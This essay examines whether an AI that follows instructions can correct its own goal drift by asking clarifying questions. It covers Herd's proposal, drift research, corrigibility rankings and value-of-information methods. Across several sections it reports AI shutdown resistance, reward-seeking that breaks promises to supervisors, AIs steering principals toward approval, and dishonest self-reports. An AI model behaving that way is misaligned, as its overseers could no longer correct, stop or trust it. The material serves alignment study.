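# Can an Instruction-Following AI Correct Its Own Drift by Asking for Clarification?

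## The claim that an AI which checks can correct its own drift

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One open question is what goal to give a system. Some proposals would have an AI act on a set of human values. Others would have it follow the instructions of a particular person or group, whom researchers call the principal. Today's commercial chatbots and AI agents roughly follow this second approach.

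People say less than they mean, so an AI that follows instructions literally will sometimes do the wrong thing. An instruction-following AI can also drift, meaning that its goals or its interpretation of instructions gradually change without the principal having chosen the change.

In a hypothetical household, an AI assistant orders the groceries. Its principal is the woman who writes the shopping list, not the supermarket, although the supermarket also sends it messages. If she lists "milk" and guests are coming, the assistant might ask whether she wants the usual oat milk or cow's milk. This is a task question, which concerns the meaning of a particular instruction. But suppose she accepts a cheaper brand a few times, and over some months the assistant drifts into buying the cheapest version of everything, which she never asked for. To reveal this drift, the assistant would have to ask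 whether she wants it to treat every list as a request to save money. That would be a goal question, which concerns the AI's own goals or its standing way of reading instructions.

Some writers on AI safety think that an AI which asks both sorts of question can catch its mistakes while they are still small.

### Herd's argument

Seth Herd, who modelled the brain with neural networks for about two decades before turning to alignment, argued for this claim in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). By artificial general intelligence (AGI), he means a system that has goals, reflects on itself and keeps learning under its own direction. He proposes giving such a system a single central goal, "do what I mean and check" (DWIMAC), which is to follow the intended meaning of an instruction and confirm it with the principal before any consequential act.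 The AI would learn what people tend to mean by what they say, rather than try to work out what the principal values deep down. Herd thinks language models already get that meaning right more than 90 percent of the time, though he cites no measurement for this.

The goal also covers what the principal has already said, what they would say now and what they will say later. So a plan that left the principal unable to give new orders would count as a failure, however well it carried out the old ones.

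Herd explains the idea with a perfect employee. When asked to prepare a set of reports for the first time, this employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish. If told to raise sales of model X, they avoid any strategy that would reduce sales of model Y, because the boss may well not want that. Even if they are quite certain, and perhaps correct, that the boss longs for a holiday, they ask before arranging a month's cover because the decision belongs to the boss. If told to create a European division, they bring the boss possible plans before committing the budget, because each plan creates and rules out different opportunities. Clarifying unclear wording is only a small part of this checking.

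In a comment under an earlier post, *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI* (2023), Herd wrote that the AI should stop and check when it either expects consequences above a threshold the principal has set or has conflicting models of what the principal might mean. He added that he would not relax these criteria much as the AI learned more about its principal's likely intentions.

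The larger claim is that the same relationship can keep the AI's goals on course, as well as its work on particular jobs, with the AI as a "collaborator in keeping it aligned". Herd says the principal should instruct the AI to tell the truth, then investigate what it understands by "the truth" and how it understands itself, with help from interpretability methods (tools for reading a model's internal workings). The principal should also tell the AI to check before doing anything consequential and to run internal reviews that predict the consequences of its plans. Then the principal should ask many questions about how the AI would interpret various commands, and frequently ask for its advice, including about how its alignment could go wrong. The principal should repeat all of this as the AI gets smarter.

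In most of that list, the human asks the AI questions. The AI asks only when it checks before a consequential act. Herd's collaborator therefore both asks questions and answers them honestly, and a system could be good at one of these and poor at the other.

The result, according to Herd, is a "broad basin of attraction" for alignment. A basin of attraction is a range of starting points from which a system moves towards the same resting state, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. So an AI that starts out only roughly aligned would become better aligned over time. The researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar claim about corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept and assist correction by its principal, but Herd explains the improvement somewhat differently. An AI whose goal is to follow instructions will probably try to get better at following them, but he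 treats this as a side effect that is helpful in some ways and dangerous if taken to an extreme. He attributes the improvement mainly to the human in charge, who can correct the AI when it drifts or when its original direction turns out to have been wrong.

His 2023 post had relied more on the AI itself. In it, he called doing what the principal means "naturally self-correcting", arguing that a smarter AI will be better at understanding what someone probably meant and at recognising when it is unsure and ought to ask.

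### The conditions he attaches

Herd claims that checking can correct drift only if the AI starts out "sort of" complying and at least sort of understanding what an instruction to tell the truth means. That partial alignment can then help produce fuller alignment. If the AI won't try to do what the principal wants, the developers have already failed and no amount of questioning will help.

The AI's abilities must also grow slowly. Herd has in mind months or years between roughly human and clearly superhuman intelligence, which the principal needs to ask the right questions, shut the system down when the answers are bad, and re-engineer it. He accepts that if the growth were fast, the risks might be severe enough to rule the scheme out. One risk is that an AI might pursue its first understanding of "follow instructions" to an extreme, for example by killing the principal after the first order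 so that nobody can interrupt it. Another is that the goal of following future commands conflicts with shutting down on command, since an AI that is switched off can't follow them.

Several of his caveats apply to asking an AI about its goals. If the AI is deceptive at its core, asking what it really wants won't work. If the technical approach is sloppy, the AI might follow instructions in some domains but not others, or follow them and still answer questions about itself dishonestly. It may also be unsure what it wants and believes, as people often are. Development may not be smooth either. A team that replaces the AI's main language model with a new, more capable architecture might find it hard to guess whether the new model is more prone to hidden reasoning, just when competition tempts the team to hurry.

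Herd has varied in how strongly he makes the claim. In the May 2024 post, he wrote that instruction-following substantially reduces the problem of keeping a learning system aligned but does not fully solve it. In a note added that September to an older post, *The alignment stability problem* (2023), he wrote that it does solve this problem, because humans stay in the loop and can monitor and correct changes, but that it leaves competing humans in charge of several self-improving AGIs. He is more guarded in the research summary now on his author page, written after his 2025 post on the problems with instruction-following. There, he says that ordering the AI to collaborate offers a route to alignment only while the AI is still under human control, and only if its developers got close enough to the target at the start. He has thought throughout that pausing development would probably be wiser,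 but he argues that following instructions is a better target than human values for people who will build AGI regardless.

### Where drift comes from

Drift can begin inside a single long task. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, define it as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In their example, an agent has to answer a question that takes several searches. The first search identifies the actress it needs, but the agent then runs three more searches on the same film. They describe a similar failure in a team of agents, where the agent that verifies answers keeps rejecting ones that are good enough. Each action looks sensible on its own, which makes the drift hard to spot while it is happening. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested models in a simulated stock-trading job and found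 that most newer ones resist pressure to abandon their assigned goal, but that many drift when they continue the work of a weaker model that has already drifted.

Drift can also build up between tasks, through what an AI remembers and concludes. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as cost-consciousness or impatience in the memories of eight models, then gave the models jobs where those preferences did not apply. The preferences still changed the settings the models chose for their tools. The rate of degraded settings was 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. All eight models showed the effect, but the team refined its 105 scenarios as a stress test, so these rates are little guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. Agents that rewrite their own skills and memory have a related weakness. In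 one case from *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, an agent that had updated itself disclosed access information unnecessarily, while its counterpart without the updates withheld it.

An AI can also drift by reflecting on its goals, even if it had no bad habit to start from. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Herd imagines an AI that thinks about the concept of "people", concludes that it includes some animals or AIs, and stores the conclusion. Its goal is still worded as being helpful and honest to people, but now covers those animals or AIs too. Herd's *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) suggests that this could happen during ordinary work, because an AI may try to understand its goals better in order to achieve them. Until recently, a chatbot's reflections vanished when the session ended. *How might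 continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), which Herd co-wrote, points out that persistent memory changes this, and that a memory shared between copies of an AI would spread one copy's conclusions to the rest. It considers the risk smaller if the memory is readable text and updates can change the AI only to a limited extent, since humans can then inspect what has changed.

Further training is another source of drift. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers tested whether the model was coming to pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained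 some copies of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and other copies on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave the copies a coding job that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing. Copies of the earlier version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 percent of the time if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For the late version the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the run. The size of the trend varied across the researchers' other tests.

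More training does not reliably undo what earlier training did. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on survey answers that mixed the opinions of two groups in known proportions. On questions the training covered, the models favoured the better-represented group more heavily than the data did. The team then tried to remove this lean from one of the models. Further training on example answers, balanced between the two groups, brought it back to about even. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers left the lean largely unchanged unless the new data clearly favoured the opposing group. The study tested survey opinions rather than goals, but retraining is one of the main tools a principal would have for correcting drift once somebody found it.

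Training also differs from the other sources of drift because the model usually cannot ask its principal during a run whether a change is welcome. It can ask only afterwards, when training has already changed the model that is asking.

### From a doubt to a correction

For a question to undo a piece of drift, five things have to happen in order.

1. The AI notices a doubt. Something has to make it register that its reading of an instruction, or its own goal, may differ from what the principal wants.
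2. It asks. Questions cost time and attention, so it must judge this one worth putting, and put it in a way that brings out the real issue.
3. It receives an answer. The principal has to be available, understand the question and know what they want, or be able to work it out.
4. It understands the answer. A reply about one purchase may or may not be meant as a rule for all of them.
5. It acts on the answer, and goes on doing so after the conversation is over.

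To correct its drift, an assistant must notice the drift, ask about it, understand the answer and change its behavior, and a failure at any step stops the correction. A shopping assistant that never notices its preference for cheap brands gets no benefit from an attentive principal, and one that notices, asks and understands has corrected nothing if it fills the next basket as before. Even when every step succeeds, the assistant removes only the error it asked about, while use, memory and training may be adding new ones, so it has to correct errors faster than they appear.

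### Task questions and goal questions

Both sorts of question involve the same steps, but the steps are not equally hard in each case, so an AI that is good at one may not be good at the other. Some skill could plausibly carry over, because both benefit from recognising uncertainty, putting it into words, and having a settled habit of leaving decisions to the principal.

When an assistant is unsure about a task, the cause is usually visible. For example, a shopping list says "milk", there are two kinds of milk, and guests are coming. But if the assistant has drifted towards thrift, nothing on the list shows it. The assistant already assumes thrift when it interprets each item, so it finds nothing unclear. Both of Herd's triggers can fail here, because no second reading conflicts with the first and no single purchase is large enough to count as consequential.

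The woman knows which milk she wants, but she may never have thought about how she wants her lists read in general. She can also judge the assistant's policy only if the assistant describes it accurately. If the assistant is unsure or wrong about what it is pursuing, she may sincerely approve of something it isn't doing.

Højmark and colleagues stress that a model which pursues what its developers intend and a model which pursues its grader's approval behave identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. A grader can fairly easily reward sensible task questions, for instance by comparing the finished job with what the user wanted. Either model would therefore be expected to score well on such questions, so a high score does not distinguish them. In the o3 versions, the difference became visible only when their beliefs about the grader changed.

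Even so, a task question can sometimes expose drift by accident. Suppose the assistant asks whether to get the cheapest butter again, and the woman, surprised, says that she never wanted the cheapest butter. She has now seen one effect of the drift, but the drift will continue unless the assistant takes her reply to be about how it has been reading all her lists, and not only about the butter.

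## How checking differs from literal obedience

A principal can correct a literal AI too. If the woman wants oat milk but writes "milk" and gets cow's milk, she can write "oat milk" on her next list. But this correction depends entirely on her, because she has to see the result, recognise it as a mistake, work out which words led to it and write better ones.

Checking lets the AI, as well as the principal, start a correction in this loop. It also lets the correction come before the AI acts, not only afterward.

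A principal can also step in while the AI is working, but by then part of the work may need undoing. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six language models as agents on long website tasks in which the user added to the request, revised it or took something back. These updates generally helped, though unevenly. Even capable agents often kept relying on assumptions from the old request, or failed to reconcile their earlier changes to the site with what the user now wanted.

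### Selling more of model X

Suppose a sales director gives three different AIs the order from Herd's example, to increase sales of model X. The plan that would sell the most units is to cut the price of X until it undercuts the company's model Y.

With a literal AI, the director discovers each missing condition through a bad result. The AI cuts the price, sales of X rise, sales of Y fall, and the AI truthfully reports that it has done what she asked. If she notices the fall and traces it to the price cut, she can tell the AI to increase sales of X without reducing sales of Y. The AI will obey that too, but its next plan may maintain sales of Y but anger the shops that stock both.

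An AI that guesses what she meant assumes she wouldn't want to lose sales of Y, so it leaves the price alone and advertises X to new customers. If the guess is right, this is the best of the three outcomes, because the AI avoids the harm without taking up her time. But the company may be about to discontinue Y, in which case she would have been glad to move its buyers to X. The AI never tells her there was a choice, so she can't correct the guess.

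An AI can't always infer what a person wants from their behaviour. A commenter on Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) gives the example of someone who keeps trying to quit smoking and failing. This behaviour fits two interpretations, that the smoking is the mistake or that the attempts to quit are, so an AI that only watches has to guess. In a comment on *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*, Herd calls it clumsy to infer people's values from their behaviour when the AI could ask them about unclear and important cases.

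An AI that checks tells the director that a price cut would sell the most units of X but take sales from Y, while advertising would sell fewer units without affecting Y. She answers that Y is being dropped anyway, and the AI cuts the price. This AI also guesses, since it had to suspect that she might care about Y to mention it. If it had asked only whether to cut the price of X, a busy director might also have overlooked Y and said yes. But it shows her its guess before acting on it, which gives her a chance to spot what it missed.

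Another commenter on Herd's 2025 post argued that perfectly doing what someone means amounts to sharing their values, so the scheme still faces the problem of teaching an AI what people value. Herd agreed that doing this perfectly would require a perfect understanding of those values. But he replied that an instruction-following AI tolerates errors better, because the principal can explain in as much detail as they like and the AI can ask as often as it needs to.

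### When a correction after the act comes too late

If the price cut turns out to be a mistake, the company can raise the price again, having lost a few weeks of sales. A literal AI with an attentive principal does nearly as well here as an AI that checks. The difference is much larger if the AI raises money for X by closing the factory that makes Y. The director sees this result just as clearly, but can't bring back the staff and suppliers with a new instruction, so a correction would have been useful only before the factory closed.

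When deciding whether to check, an AI should consider how hard an act is to undo as well as how large it is. A big price cut may need less checking than deleting one small customer database. The extreme case is an act that leaves the principal unable to give orders, because it also prevents every later correction.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, measures irreversibility numerically. The AI estimates how well the world would serve each of a set of side aims, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after an act. The penalty for the act is the average size of the change. Suppose there are four side aims, and one is being able to sell Y next year. Closing the factory might lower that score from 1 to 0, which would add 0.25 to the penalty. The AI doesn't need to know that the director cares about Y, or to find her instruction unclear. However, somebody has to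 choose side aims that cover the options worth keeping.

Checking also matters for errors that the principal would never see. Sales of Y might slip by 3 percent in a year when the whole market is weak. The director would blame the market, so a literal AI would get no new instruction. But the AI chose the plan and may well have forecast its effect on Y, so it could easily have told her. Checking lets them catch an error that either of them sees, but not one that both miss, such as the shopping assistant's drift towards thrift.

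### The last-instruction problem

All this assumes that the AI will accept correction, which Herd questions in a 2025 post. He thinks current training teaches models to fulfil the last instruction they received. An AI that cares above all about fetching the coffee will fail to fetch it if somebody switches the AI off or gives it another goal. If it is capable enough to see this, it has a reason to prevent both. Herd had valued instruction-following partly because it seemed to include stopping on command, and he says this problem directly undermines that appeal.

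The objection affects some questions more than others. If the AI is trying to do what the director meant, it benefits when her answer explains her meaning, but if she changes her mind in answering, it fails at the task it had. When the AI asks whether it may cut the price, it risks hearing that she no longer wants to push X at all, so an AI devoted to selling X would do better not to ask, or to word the question so that she says yes. The objection applies most to goal questions, because the answer may replace the AI's whole way of reading instructions. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, makes the same point about training. An AI that has only partly learned its intended goal often has reason to avoid further updates, since most goals are better served by an AI that keeps pursuing them.

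The philosopher David Thorstad is less worried about resistance of this kind. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he describes telling his dog to drop something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but once told to drop it, he prefers to drop it. An AI could likewise prefer to finish its task and also prefer to stop if someone asks. The request is also evidence that the AI should stop, since a person who interrupts has probably seen something wrong. Both arguments work only if the AI cares what people want, and Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts catastrophic resistance must argue that it will care very little. Herd's objection concerns an AI whose training rewarded finishing the last instruction, so the two disagree mainly about what training will produce.

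### Herd's repairs

The best fix Herd proposes is to make the AI value the next instruction above the current one. He suspects that this would be difficult to train, so developers might instead add to every order that the AI should accept and follow future commands first and pursue the task second. The sales AI would then lose nothing it ranks highly when the director changes the plan. It would also have a reason to make sure she can still give orders. Herd adds that the AI might need careful instructions not to coerce her into giving them.

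But the AI's highest goal now counts against shutting down, a conflict that Herd had already noted in 2024. Shutdown was the central case when researchers first wrote about corrigibility. Herd considers the reply that an AI which does everything it is told except shut down would be good enough, but guesses that developers would want the off switch anyway. So he adds another layer and arrives at a ranked list of standing instructions:

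1. Shut down if told to, and perhaps also if the principal is missing or would probably want it.
2. Stay open to future instructions from the principal.
3. Carry out the last instruction.

He says this feels "uncomfortably like a clumsy hack", but he expects developers might try it because language models already handle several ranked goals fairly well.

A small test supports him up to a point. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) studied models that were told, while working through a set of maths problems, that a shutdown would interrupt them. Some tried to avoid the shutdown. When the researchers stated that allowing it took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, all three models they tested complied in every run. One commenter objected that such wording fixes a single behaviour without changing the reasoning behind it. A member of the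 team replied that the models were just trying to complete their assigned task, and that the experiment was no longer evidence of a general drive to survive. Herd's objection holds even without such a drive, because it requires only an AI that puts an unfinished task first, as some of these models did before the priority was made clear.

The ranking may be fragile, however. The researchers don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they found that similar wording from another group worked less well. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions. Thorstad points out that the models in that study had no chance to do significant harm, so it is weak evidence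 of how they would behave when the stakes are high.

Nayebi gives a ranking of this kind a mathematical form. In his simplest model, the AI can act at once, wait for a human's permission or shut itself off. It scores each option on deference to the human, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, caution and usefulness, with weights *α*₁ to *α*₅ in that order. Waiting scores +1 for deference and the other two options score −1, so failing to wait costs 2*α*₁. The most the AI could gain in return from truthfulness, caution and usefulness is 2*α*₃ + *α*₄ + 2*Bα*₅, where *B* is a cap on how much good or harm the task can do. Waiting is therefore always best if

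*α*₁ > *α*₃ + ½*α*₄ + *Bα*₅.

The AI waits no matter how sure it is of its plan. Without the cap, a valuable enough task could outweigh deference. If the AI learns its scores imperfectly, Nayebi can still bound the probability of failure, but the bound loosens as the errors grow or as the gaps between the weights shrink. He also proves that an AI can meet these conditions and still do harm. To show that the human benefits overall, he has to assume that the human refuses permission whenever acting looks worse than stopping.

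Hudson's fix changes the reward instead of ranking instructions. The version presented at the machine learning conference ICML, *Corrigibility Transformation*, has the AI predict the reward it would earn if it could block updates to its goal without any penalty. The AI then gets the predicted reward even if it accepts an update. In the sales example, the AI would be rewarded as though the director had left the plan alone, so it would lose nothing if she changed her mind. This removes a reason to avoid asking her, but doesn't by itself give the AI a reason to ask.

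### Checking as a rule and wanting to be corrected

In Herd's ranked list, the AI accepts correction because a standing instruction requires it to, and developers could add a similar instruction to check. The director can read such a rule, test it and rewrite it. But the rule applies only to what its wording covers. An AI told to ask before spending more than $10,000 need not ask about a price cut, which isn't spending, and could split one large purchase into two to avoid asking. It could also ask as required and then give the answer little weight. And since the rule is itself an instruction, the AI's interpretation of words such as "consequential" can drift, as it can with any other instruction.

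An AI that wanted to be corrected would ask for clarification in cases no rule covers and report faults nobody had asked about. Herd discusses a proposal of this kind by the researcher Max Harms, who would make corrigibility the AI's only goal. Herd thinks this is probably the better target, because it avoids the last-instruction problem and the unpredictable effects of training an AI towards several goals at once. The proposal wouldn't settle who counts as the principal or stop a principal from giving terrible orders, and Herd doubts that developers will adopt it.

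Training an AI to want correction can fail in ways that are harder to see. The AI might learn to want the principal's approval instead, and would then choose questions likely to get a yes. The director couldn't find this fault by reading a rule. Correction might also be only one of several things the AI wants. Developers already train models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and any of these goals could give an AI a reason to resist correction.

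### The case for literal obedience

The best argument for a literal AI is that people can predict what it will do. Anyone who reads the order knows what to expect, and an auditor can compare the order with what the AI did. If something goes wrong, the fault is in the wording, where the principal can find it. An AI that interprets orders can also be wrong about what the principal means, and she can't inspect its interpretation. That interpretation can also drift. An assistant that buys exactly the brand and size on the list can't start choosing cheaper products, so there is less drift to correct.

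Literal obedience works well when an instruction specifies an act, such as buying a particular carton of milk. "Increase sales of model X" specifies a result, and even a literal AI has to choose how to achieve it. The more capable an AI is, the more often people will want to give it such instructions. Language models are also less predictable than the case for literal obedience assumes. In Google DeepMind's test, small changes in wording greatly changed what the models did. An AI devoted to the exact words of its last order also has the clearest reason to resist a new one.

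A principal can still get much of this predictability from an AI that checks, though this takes more time. The AI would first interpret the instruction, list the exact steps it intends to take, and follow them to the letter once she approves. If a step then proved impossible, it would have to ask her before trying anything else.

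## When asking a question is worth its cost

Every question takes some of the principal's time, so an AI that asks for clarification needs a way to decide which questions to ask. Decision theorists worked out a rule for this in the 1960s. The AI estimates how good the result will be if it acts now, and how good it will be if it hears the answer first. The difference is the value of information, and the AI should ask if this outweighs the time the question takes.

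Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, put the rule in a form that a language model can use. The value of asking a question *q* is

VoI(*q*) = Σᵢ *P*(*y*ᵢ) · max EU(*a* | *y*ᵢ) − max EU(*a*).

Here *y*ᵢ is one of the answers the principal might give, and *P*(*y*ᵢ) is the probability the AI assigns to hearing it. EU(*a*) is the expected utility of an act *a* if the AI acts now, and EU(*a* | *y*ᵢ) is its expected utility once the AI has revised its beliefs in the light of the answer. In both places, "max" means that the AI picks the best act available. It works out expected utility from

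EU(*a*) = Σⱼ *b*(*θ*ⱼ) · *U*(*θ*ⱼ, *a*),

where *θ*ⱼ is something the principal might have meant, *b*(*θ*ⱼ) is the AI's probability that she meant it, and *U*(*θ*ⱼ, *a*) is how well the act would turn out if she did. If a question costs *c*, the AI asks when VoI(*q*) > *c*. With several questions to choose from, it asks the one with the largest surplus, revises its beliefs and repeats the calculation until no question is worth its cost.

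### Cleaning up the old files

An office manager tells an AI to "clean up the old files". She may want them archived or deleted. Archiving scores 10 if she meant archiving and 6 if she meant deletion, because the files still take up space. Deleting scores 10 if she meant deletion and −100 if she meant archiving, because the files are gone.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she meant deletion. Archiving now has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, and deleting now has an expected score of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−100) = −78, so without an answer the AI should archive. If it asks and she tells it what she meant, it scores 10 either way. Her answer therefore raises the expected score by 10 − 9.2 = 0.8. If asking lowers the score by 0.5, the AI should ask, because it still comes out 0.3 ahead. If asking lowers the score by 1, it should archive the files without asking.

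The value of asking changes with the AI's beliefs:

| Chance that she meant deletion | Best act now | Expected score | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Archive | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 20% | Archive | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | Archive | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | Delete | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 99.9% | Delete | 9.89 | 0.11 |

If asking has a cost of 0.5, the AI should archive without asking when it is 90 percent sure she meant archiving, but it should ask when it is 99 percent sure she meant deletion.

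These values assume that her answer is always right. *Beyond expected values* (2023), which applies the same theory to environmental decisions, notes that the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of imperfect information. In this example, the value falls quickly as her replies become less reliable. Suppose the manager is in a hurry and one in twenty of her replies is wrong. If she says "delete", there is still a 17 percent chance that she meant archiving, which is too high to risk deletion. The AI would archive whatever she said, so asking is worth nothing. Her replies would have to be right about 99.7 percent of the time to justify asking at a cost of 0.5.

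### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR around this rule. They treat a conversation as an assistance game, in which the user and the assistant share a score but only the user knows what the user wants. The score is how well the result fits the user's intention, minus the cost of the messages. In their question-answering version, REVOIR does the following at each turn:

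1. A language model suggests five things the user may have meant and rates how well each fits the conversation so far. REVOIR turns the ratings into probabilities.
2. The model drafts five questions. For each question and each possible meaning, it simulates the user's reply, revises the probabilities, drafts the response it would then give, and scores that response.
3. REVOIR subtracts the cost of the messages. It asks the best question if this comes out ahead of responding now.

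The simulated replies come from an internal model of the user, which is the same language model playing someone who meant one particular thing. The cost function counts words. The cost is zero up to a budget the user sets, such as 100 words to read and 50 to write, and then rises steadily, reaching 1, the score of a perfect response, at twice the budget.

REVOIR can also account for the user correcting the AI afterwards. If the office manager could correct the AI at the same cost as answering a question, asking first would always cost 0.5, while archiving first would cost 0.5 only in the 20 percent of cases where she wanted deletion, or 0.1 on average. The AI should then archive the files and wait, as long as she will notice and report a mistake, but it can't do the same with deletion.

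The first test of REVOIR used CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with one language model playing the user and another scoring the answers from 0 to 1. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, REVOIR scored up to 0.55 after an average of 5.6 questions, compared with 0.49 for answering directly. An assistant that kept asking until it was sure enough of the user's meaning scored 0.52 after 3.9 questions. When the user could also correct answers, REVOIR needed 3.9 questions and corrections in total at the same word budget, while the other assistant's total rose to 11.9. A method that sampled twenty responses at each turn and took a vote scored slightly higher than REVOIR, at 0.56, but used more than three times as much computation.

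Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was also an exception, scoring higher by answering directly than with any method that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film, and the scoring didn't penalise the extra length. An AI can cover several meanings in one answer to a factual question, but it can't do the same when it must choose between actions, such as keeping or deleting a file.

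The second test, ADAPT, is closer to an agent's work. The assistant prepares meals in a simulated household for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. After seeing examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. A model trained to ask questions in this setting satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched the assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

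### Choosing the most informative question

Many methods choose the question with the greatest expected information gain, which is how much the AI expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty. They usually measure uncertainty as entropy:

*H* = −Σⱼ *b*(*θ*ⱼ) log₂ *b*(*θ*ⱼ).

An even choice between two meanings has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0.

In *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), a model keeps a list of hypotheses with a probability for each. It drafts three questions, predicts possible replies and follow-up questions, and picks the question with the greatest expected total gain. After the real reply, it lowers the probability of hypotheses that fit badly but doesn't rule them out, since the reply may be vague or mistaken. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 46.0 percent of a set of murder mysteries this way, compared with 27.6 percent when simply prompted to ask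 questions or name the murderer. In Twenty Questions, its success rate rose from 57.7 to 82.9 percent.

Looking ahead can help because, as *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, an AI sometimes has to ask a less informative question before it can ask a very informative one. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which its developers list as a limitation. But looking further ahead by simulating many conversations is expensive. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, instead trained models to ask informative questions without the simulation. This more than doubled a small model's success at Twenty Questions, and cost less than a twenty-fifth as much to run as a method that simulates replies. The simulation method did better in two of their four comparisons.

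Information gain works well in guessing games because the only aim is to identify something. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the value of information reduces to information gain when the only reward is being sure of what the user meant. In other tasks, the two measures can differ. With a 20 percent chance that the office manager meant deletion, asking her which she meant would yield 0.72 bits. If the AI also had no idea which of two names she would prefer for the archive folder, asking about that would yield a full bit, so an AI that maximised information gain would ask about the name first. If the AI were 99 percent sure that she meant deletion, asking which she meant would yield only 0.08 bits, although the answer would be worth more than at 20 percent.

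A version of REVOIR that sought information gain asked up to nine questions on CondAmbigQA and still scored slightly lower than the original.

### Why not always ask, or ask when unsure?

An AI that always asks will ask even when the answer can't change what it does. By "old" files, the manager may mean files that were created long ago or files from projects that have ended. If both descriptions pick out the same files, asking her which she meant wastes her time.

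Needless questions can also make the work worse. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) made a model ask a question before every answer on a set of queries about financial tables. Only 16 percent of the queries were ambiguous, and the model scored 0.177, compared with 0.312 when it answered directly. Asking first helped slightly on another set, where 79 percent of the queries were ambiguous. They then trained the model with rewards for informative questions and penalties for needless ones. On the financial queries, the trained model asked questions about 87 percent of the ambiguous ones and 26 percent of the clear ones, and scored 0.795.

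Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, found something similar with customer-service agents. As they raised the number of questions allowed, the success rate climbed from about 15 percent to over 21 percent, then levelled off or fell. They think the extra conversation distracts the agent. In theory, an answer that takes no time or effort to get can never make a decision worse on average, because the AI can always ignore it, but current models evidently don't always manage to do so.

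A question may also delay other work. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied several agents that share one person's attention and can search old records instead of asking. If one agent asks something it could have looked up, another may have to wait for an answer that only the person can give. But an agent with other work should sometimes ask early, since it can do that work while it waits. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that estimated how the tasks would delay each other cut total costs by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

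An AI that asks only when it is unsure avoids many needless questions, but it ignores the stakes. With the old files, it should go ahead if it is 90 percent sure the user wants them archived, but ask even if it is 99 percent sure the user wants them deleted, so no single confidence threshold would be right. Dong and colleagues compared an agent that used a fixed confidence threshold with one that used the value of information, in a game where guessing an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. In one comparison with the same penalty for each question, the value-of-information agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after the other had stopped. Across these and other tasks, including flight choices and online shopping, the value-of-information agent matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

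Whether a question is worth asking also depends on whether the answer could help, as well as on the risk of failure. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that two tasks can be equally likely to fail when a quick question would save only one of them. The other may already have gone too far wrong for an answer to help.

### What the rule takes for granted

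The rule depends on the AI's own estimates of the probabilities and the stakes. In REVOIR, the same language model suggests what the user might mean, estimates how likely each meaning is, simulates the user and scores the results. If the model doesn't suggest the true meaning, the calculation leaves out the benefit of discovering it.

REVOIR does tolerate some errors in its model of the user. In one test, the simulated user answered a fifth of the questions with unhelpful replies such as "I don't remember exactly", which REVOIR's model did not account for. REVOIR still scored highest when its answer ended the conversation. But the test covered only unhelpful replies, so it doesn't show whether REVOIR also tolerates errors about the stakes.

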